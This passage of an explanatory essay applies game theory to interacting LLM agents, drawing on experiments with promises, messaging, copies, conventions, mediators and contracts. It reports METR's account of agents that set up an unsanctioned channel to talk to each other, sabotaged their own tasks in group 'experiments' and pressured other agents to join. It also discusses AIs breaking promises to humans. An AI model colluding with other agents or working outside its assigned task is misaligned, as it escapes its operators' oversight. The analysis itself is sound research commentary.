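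The improvement is so large partly because, without messages, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched actions after more than 90 per cent of rounds. They did this even in Harmony, where a player can only lose by leaving the cooperative action. Most pairs in which both agents alternated perfectly did so in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action could produce this pattern.

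Ending the alternation could account for much of the higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma tested, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. Two agents that alternate in step between the two average 2, so settling on cooperation gains them 1 per round. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon, which both switched less often to begin with. In a few cases messages increased switching, always when the game had a social or team setting.

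The researchers also tested whether the content of the message mattered. For decisions from the recorded games, they calculated how likely the model was to switch if its prompt contained the partner's real message, unrelated text or no message. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced it slightly more than the real message did.

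The content of the messages seems to matter for Qwen, but some of the effect comes from just having extra text in the prompt. Unrelated text made all four models switch actions more often when the prompt presented it as coming from the partner. The experiment doesn't show whether agents kept their promises, because it counted changes of action and didn't compare actions with messages.

### Does it help if messages arrive late?

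Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave two agents a choice between attacking and doing nothing in each period. The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. The first attack ends the game. Agents didn't know how many periods there would be, though the game stopped after ten if nobody had attacked. The agents used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini, with 20 games per model in each version:

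| Version | Games with an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% |
| Two agents, public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know that there are ten periods | 100% |

The second row is weak evidence that agents reassured each other with promises of peace, because each agent sent its message together with its action and the other could read it only in the next period. Of the 34 attacks in games with messages, 33 came in the first period, before either agent had read anything. GPT-5 Mini often wrote that it would do nothing "this period" and asked the other agent to do the same, but its opponent saw this only after the period had ended.

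Once agents got through the first period, peace almost always lasted, with or without messages. Only one of the 29 remaining games without messages and one of the 47 with messages later ended in an attack. Reading each other's promises can therefore have made very little difference to the number of attacks.

The agents still behaved differently in the first period. About half the agents attacked at some point in the games without messages, and about a quarter did in the games with them. The agents had to fill in a message field in both versions, so the act of writing can't explain the difference by itself. In the games with messages, each agent knew the other agent could read its messages later. The agents may have expected future talk to make peace easier to maintain, or the mention of a public channel may have made the situation seem more cooperative. Letting agents read each other's messages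 before the first move would show what promises add.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either of these two versions, so messages couldn't reduce its attacks. GPT-5 Mini's share of games with an attack fell by 45 percentage points, half of the total reduction across the four models. Some agents used their messages to say honestly that they were attacking. One GPT-5 agent replied to an offer of peace by saying that attack was dominant and that it was attacking now.

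All four models attacked in every game when they knew the number of periods, and 60 of those 80 games ended in the first period. Several agents explained their attacks by reasoning backward from period ten. People often cooperate to some extent in long games with a known end, but in these games an agent couldn't try cooperating again after a single attack.

### Do the two tests predict which promises agents keep?

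By Farrell and Rabin's two tests, a promise to cooperate in the diner's dilemma or a public goods game is neither self-committing (the speaker would want to keep it if it were believed) nor self-signalling (the speaker would want it believed only if it were true). In Shi and colleagues' experiment with self-chosen promises, each of the three models broke at least 89 per cent of its promises in the first round of both games. GPT and Claude behaved as the tests predict. But the Llama agents in the diner's dilemma mostly broke promises to order the expensive dish, even though they would have gained by keeping them.

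In the other four games, a promise to play one's part in an equilibrium is self-committing if the others' promises fit with it, and the speaker has nothing to gain in that round by misleading the others. For example, a player who plans to make little effort in the weakest-link game gets the same payoff however much harder the others work. So we would expect agents to keep most of these promises. The share they broke in the first round ranged from zero for Claude in the weakest-link game to 100 per cent for Llama in El Farol.

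This isn't necessarily evidence against the tests, because the published rates count all the promises in a game together. If three of five agents announce that they will go to the bar, the announced actions aren't an equilibrium, and one of the three should stay at home. A proper test of the theory would separate cases where the announced actions formed an equilibrium from those where they didn't.

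We can't learn from these six games whether the second test matters once a promise has passed the first. That requires a game like Aumann's stag hunt, where a hunter who plans to hunt hares gains by persuading the other to hunt the stag. Lorè and colleagues' stag hunt has this property, since a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 otherwise. Messages still made the agents cooperate more. But they had about the same effect in Harmony, where no one needs a promise, and in the prisoner's dilemma, where only the prospect of future rounds could have given the agents a reason to keep their promises. This suggests that the messages worked mainly by making the agents' play steadier, whether or not their promises were credible.

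Clark and colleagues' Manchester experiment would be a better model for a test. Researchers could have language models play Cooper's and Aumann's games once each, announcing their own intentions and writing no private plan. In Manchester, players who had both promised to take the risk kept their word far more often in Cooper's game than in Aumann's. A similar gap would suggest that the second test matters for language models too. If half of the prompts left out the instruction to maximise the payout, the researchers could also see how many promises the models broke because of that instruction.

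## What should a model of interacting AI agents assume?

A prediction of how two AI agents will play a game depends on their payoffs, what each agent knows when it acts, how their choices are related, and what they can enforce. Changing any of the last three assumptions can reverse the prediction.

### Who sees what before acting?

Two hunters both go for the stag if the second sees the first one's choice before making his own, but they may both hunt hares if he doesn't. With software agents, the analyst can often tell which game they are playing by checking the logs for what text each agent had received when it chose. A promise that arrives after the choice, as in Chupilkin's experiment, can't affect that round.

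Agents may also see records of earlier games, but an analyst shouldn't assume that they use these records well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where rational players who meet once defect: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, where two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. It scored payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent, when everyone defects, to 100 per cent, when everyone cooperates.

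In one version, partners changed every round, and each agent saw what its new partner had done in the last three rounds. The models averaged 32 per cent. In another version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help them tell a cheat from an agent that had punished a cheat. They averaged 23 per cent. Results varied so much between games that this difference may be chance, but the extra information didn't produce the benefit that theory suggests.

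### Whose payoffs count?

The firm that operates an agent may want profit, the prompt may set a slightly different goal, and training may have given the agent habits that serve neither. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, sometimes identified a dominant action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which the payoffs don't explain.

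A small change to the prompt can turn one game into another. Suppose each agent in the reference prisoner's dilemma is prompted to add w times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w is above 2/3, and the game is Chicken when w is between 1/4 and 2/3.

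An operator may deliberately give an agent goals that differ from the operator's own. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Center on Long-Term Risk) gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market, regardless of profit. Such a manager will resist a new competitor when the owners would have given in. This deters the competitor only if it can verify the manager's goals.

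Agents may also act for a group that nobody told them to serve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents had separate tasks but had found a way to exchange messages. Some joined what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which endangered their own task to gather information for the others. For example, agents volunteered to try to take down the program that their own task depended on. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task too. In a number of cases, agents crashed or ended their own runs while giving the group useful information.

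This is evidence against assuming that each agent cares only about its own task, but it doesn't show how much the agents cared about the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter told an agent that its score was already lost while the experiment could save "hundreds". Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of completing its task and, by volunteering, can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Volunteering gives up 0.05 expected successes of its own and adds 3 for the others, so the agent should volunteer even if it values another agent's success only one fiftieth as much as its own. Recruiting agents that were likely to complete their own tasks would be a much stronger test of how much they cared about the others.

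i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin, who stresses that they are only hypotheses. Agents trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated requests, they may imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The analyst would have to model these differently. If agents give in to pressure, they should volunteer much less often when nobody asks them. If training has taught them to value the group's success, they should volunteer whenever they can see that it would help.

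### Are the players independent?

Two agents that run on the same model with the same prompt may well make the same choice. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this can justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the argument from Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality in 1985. If two players know that they reason in the same way, they know that they will reach the same conclusion. They will either both cooperate or both defect, so each is choosing between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

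Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players aren't perfectly alike. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3r, and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they think a player should count only what an action causes. Suppose Rowena is playing against a copy of herself. Her choice may be evidence about what the copy will do, just as people carrying umbrellas may be evidence that it will rain, but it can't change what the copy does. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, she expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting gains her 1 + p whatever p is.

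Supporters of cooperation point out that two cooperators get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist replies that the cooperators were lucky to have cooperative partners, and that either would have got 5 by defecting while the other cooperated. But if the players really are copies, a player who defected would have had a partner who defected too. The two sides disagree about whether Rowena may treat the copy's choice as fixed when she compares her options. An experiment can't settle this, because both sides agree about what each pair would earn.

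The decision is easier for the company that trains both copies, because its training causes the behaviour of both. If it wants both to do well, even a causal decision theorist would advise it to train them to cooperate with each other.

An analyst who uses r also has to measure it carefully, because copies can often choose alike without one copy's choice being evidence about the other's. Suppose every copy of a model cooperates at random 90 per cent of the time, and the copies know this. Two copies choose alike 82 per cent of the time, which is above 5/7. But their choices are independent, so a copy has a 90 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator whatever it does. It expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, and both sides of the dispute would tell it to defect. A copy's own choice is evidence about the other's only if the copy is unsure what tendency they share.

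Copies of the same model may also both defect. Tewolde and colleagues tested every pairing of their models, including each model with itself. In games played once, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

### Do the agents share conventions?

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets 1 for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

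A pair that trains together may settle on the third lever and score 1 every time, while another pair does equally well with the seventh. If we swap partners between the pairs, everyone gets 0. If many pairs trained this way and settled on each of the nine levers equally often, agents from different pairs would match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do far better by pulling the tenth lever, the only one that differs from all the others.

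Hu and colleagues' remedy is to randomly relabel the interchangeable parts of the game during training, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary names such as "lever three". However, the agents still need a unique option to coordinate on. If two levers paid 0.9 and the other eight paid 1, agents that chose at random between the two 0.9 levers would match only half the time and average 0.45.

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may already share some conventions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an answer, some guessed what a partner would pick, and others tried to match a partner. The main score was the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave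 the same answer, multiplied by the number of options.

When simply picking an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. When they had to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle while people also used other cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

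More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Two agents that do this with differently ordered lists will choose different options. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, so tests on copies of one model probably overstate how well agents from different companies would coordinate.

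*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) checks for arbitrary habits of this kind with two versions of the battle of the sexes that differ only in which option each player prefers. If a model chooses "A" in both, it is probably following the label.

People who deal with AI agents bring their own expectations. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, had people play a public goods game and a weakest-link game for money. The subjects couldn't use AI themselves, but in some groups they knew that the other members could. These subjects contributed less to the public good and made less effort in the weakest-link game than subjects in groups without AI. They also expected less of the others, but the proportion willing to match other people's contributions hardly changed. This suggests that lower expectations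 caused at least part of the decline.

Such a decline can matter a lot in a large group. In a weakest-link game with fourteen others, a player whose confidence that each of them will make the effort falls from 95 to 90 per cent should think it less than half as likely as before that all fourteen will.

### What can replace a contract?

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation rational. In one, the same agents met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In another, agents could let a mediator decide for them by following a published plan. In a third, they could sign contracts that required payments for particular actions. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on which to use.

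In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A suitable mediator would cooperate for both players if both delegated and defect for a player who delegated alone, so neither player could lose by delegating. A suitable contract would make cooperation dominant by requiring a lone defector to pay the cooperator more than 1.

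The first column of results gives the average when all six models were equally common. The second gives the average after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners with visible records | 23–32% | – |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
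| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators did best, but both rely on something that binds the agents, since someone must collect the contract's payments and the mediator must follow its plan. For agents that can't bind themselves, the figures for repeated play and visible records are more relevant. The 99 per cent figure for repeated play is encouraging, but it assumes that operators keep switching to whichever of the six models earns most. Tewolde and colleagues prove that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so none guarantees cooperation.

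### Will more capable agents be able to bind themselves?

Leskelä examines several ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to each other. They might read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, or jointly build a much more powerful system to check whether each means what it says. One system could also vouch for another to a third system that trusts the first, or set up a simple device that reacts automatically.

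She finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of these. Neural networks may be as hard for each other to read as human brains are for us. Even a system that others can read may have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A powerful checker may take more resources than the agreements are worth, and a simple device can't represent a complicated agreement. But she thinks it may be easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because the victim of a threat has no reason to help verify it.

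*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* concerns a different relationship, between humans and an AI that later becomes superintelligent. It argues that such an AI probably won't value promises for their own sake, and that humans will be unable to punish it for breaking one. Even an AI that could bind itself would be unable to prove this to humans.

The website compares this with buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying makes sense only if you are more than 80 per cent sure that the car works. If you can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones and fewer than 80 per cent are honest, even the honest ones can't sell to you.

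The argument about punishment applies to any agent that doesn't mind breaking its word. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sees a 60 per cent chance of not needing its partner after this round has a δ of at most 0.4, which is too low for the grim trigger to stop it defecting. The claim that an AI won't value promises is less certain. The website argues that human honour is an accident of evolution that AI training is unlikely to reproduce. It accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals but predicts that a superintelligence won't, which nobody can test yet. Current models keep many promises in some games and few in others, so their behaviour doesn't settle the question.

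According to both Leskelä and the website, a commitment is useful only if the other side can check it. The website expresses more confidence than Leskelä that two superintelligences could check each other's commitments, partly because of the results on FairBot. Leskelä's caution seems better justified for systems like today's, because nobody knows how to analyse their neural networks in that way.

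Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how an agreement can lose its appeal as the parties learn more. Suppose two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and each values every tenfold increase equally. Each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. But once one of them knows that it can win, keeping the agreement means giving up 5,000 units. Forethought suggests that the two could grow in step, so that neither can win outright, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own makers. An analyst should therefore ask whether each party will still need the other when it has to carry out its side of the agreement.

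### Two purchasing agents

Suppose two firms each let an AI agent buy the same component. The agents can place a joint bulk order, which goes through only if both take part, or buy alone from their regular supplier. An agent that tries to order jointly by itself saves nothing. The regular supplier has a limited number of discounted parts, so buying alone saves slightly more if the other agent isn't buying there too. The savings, in thousands of dollars, are the payoffs in Aumann's stag hunt:

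| | Joint order | Buy alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint order** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Buy alone** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

We first assume that the agents choose simultaneously and independently, and that each cares only about its own firm's savings. Each should then order jointly only if it is more than 7/8 sure that the other will. We now change one assumption at a time.

**Visibility.** If the first agent places a binding order that the second can see, the second joins and both save 9. If the first agent can still cancel, the second should join only if it thinks the chance of cancellation is below one in eight.

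**Payoffs.** If both agents are prompted to maximize combined savings, the total is 18 when both order jointly, 8 when only one does and 14 when they buy separately. Each agent should now order jointly if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 3/8. If the agents are instead prompted to count a failed order as a loss of 5, and each again considers only its own firm, the threshold rises to 12/13.

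**Independence.** If the agents are copies that make the same choice with probability r, then by Hofstadter's reasoning they should order jointly when r is above 4/5. A causal reasoner still needs to know what the other copy is likely to do. If it is inclined to order jointly, it can expect the same of the copy, which makes ordering jointly the best response, but the same is true of buying alone.

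**Conventions.** Suppose there are two equally good bulk suppliers, and the agents have to choose the same one. If both try to order jointly but pick a supplier at random, each saves only 4.5 on average, and either would do better by buying alone. They need a convention, such as choosing the supplier that comes first in the alphabet.

Suppose a person replaces one of the agents and is 90 per cent sure of another human buyer but only 85 per cent sure of one who uses AI. That difference is enough to make the person buy alone when the other buyer uses AI.

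**Enforcement.** A trading platform could offer a conditional order, which buys jointly if the other agent does the same and otherwise buys from the regular supplier. An agent that uses it saves 9 if the other uses it too and 7 if the other buys alone. The agent never does worse than by buying alone, so it no longer has to be 7/8 sure that the other will buy jointly. The firms only have to trust the platform to carry out the orders as written. A conditional order works much like the mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. In their stag hunt, mediators solved the problem even for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B, while contracts did not.
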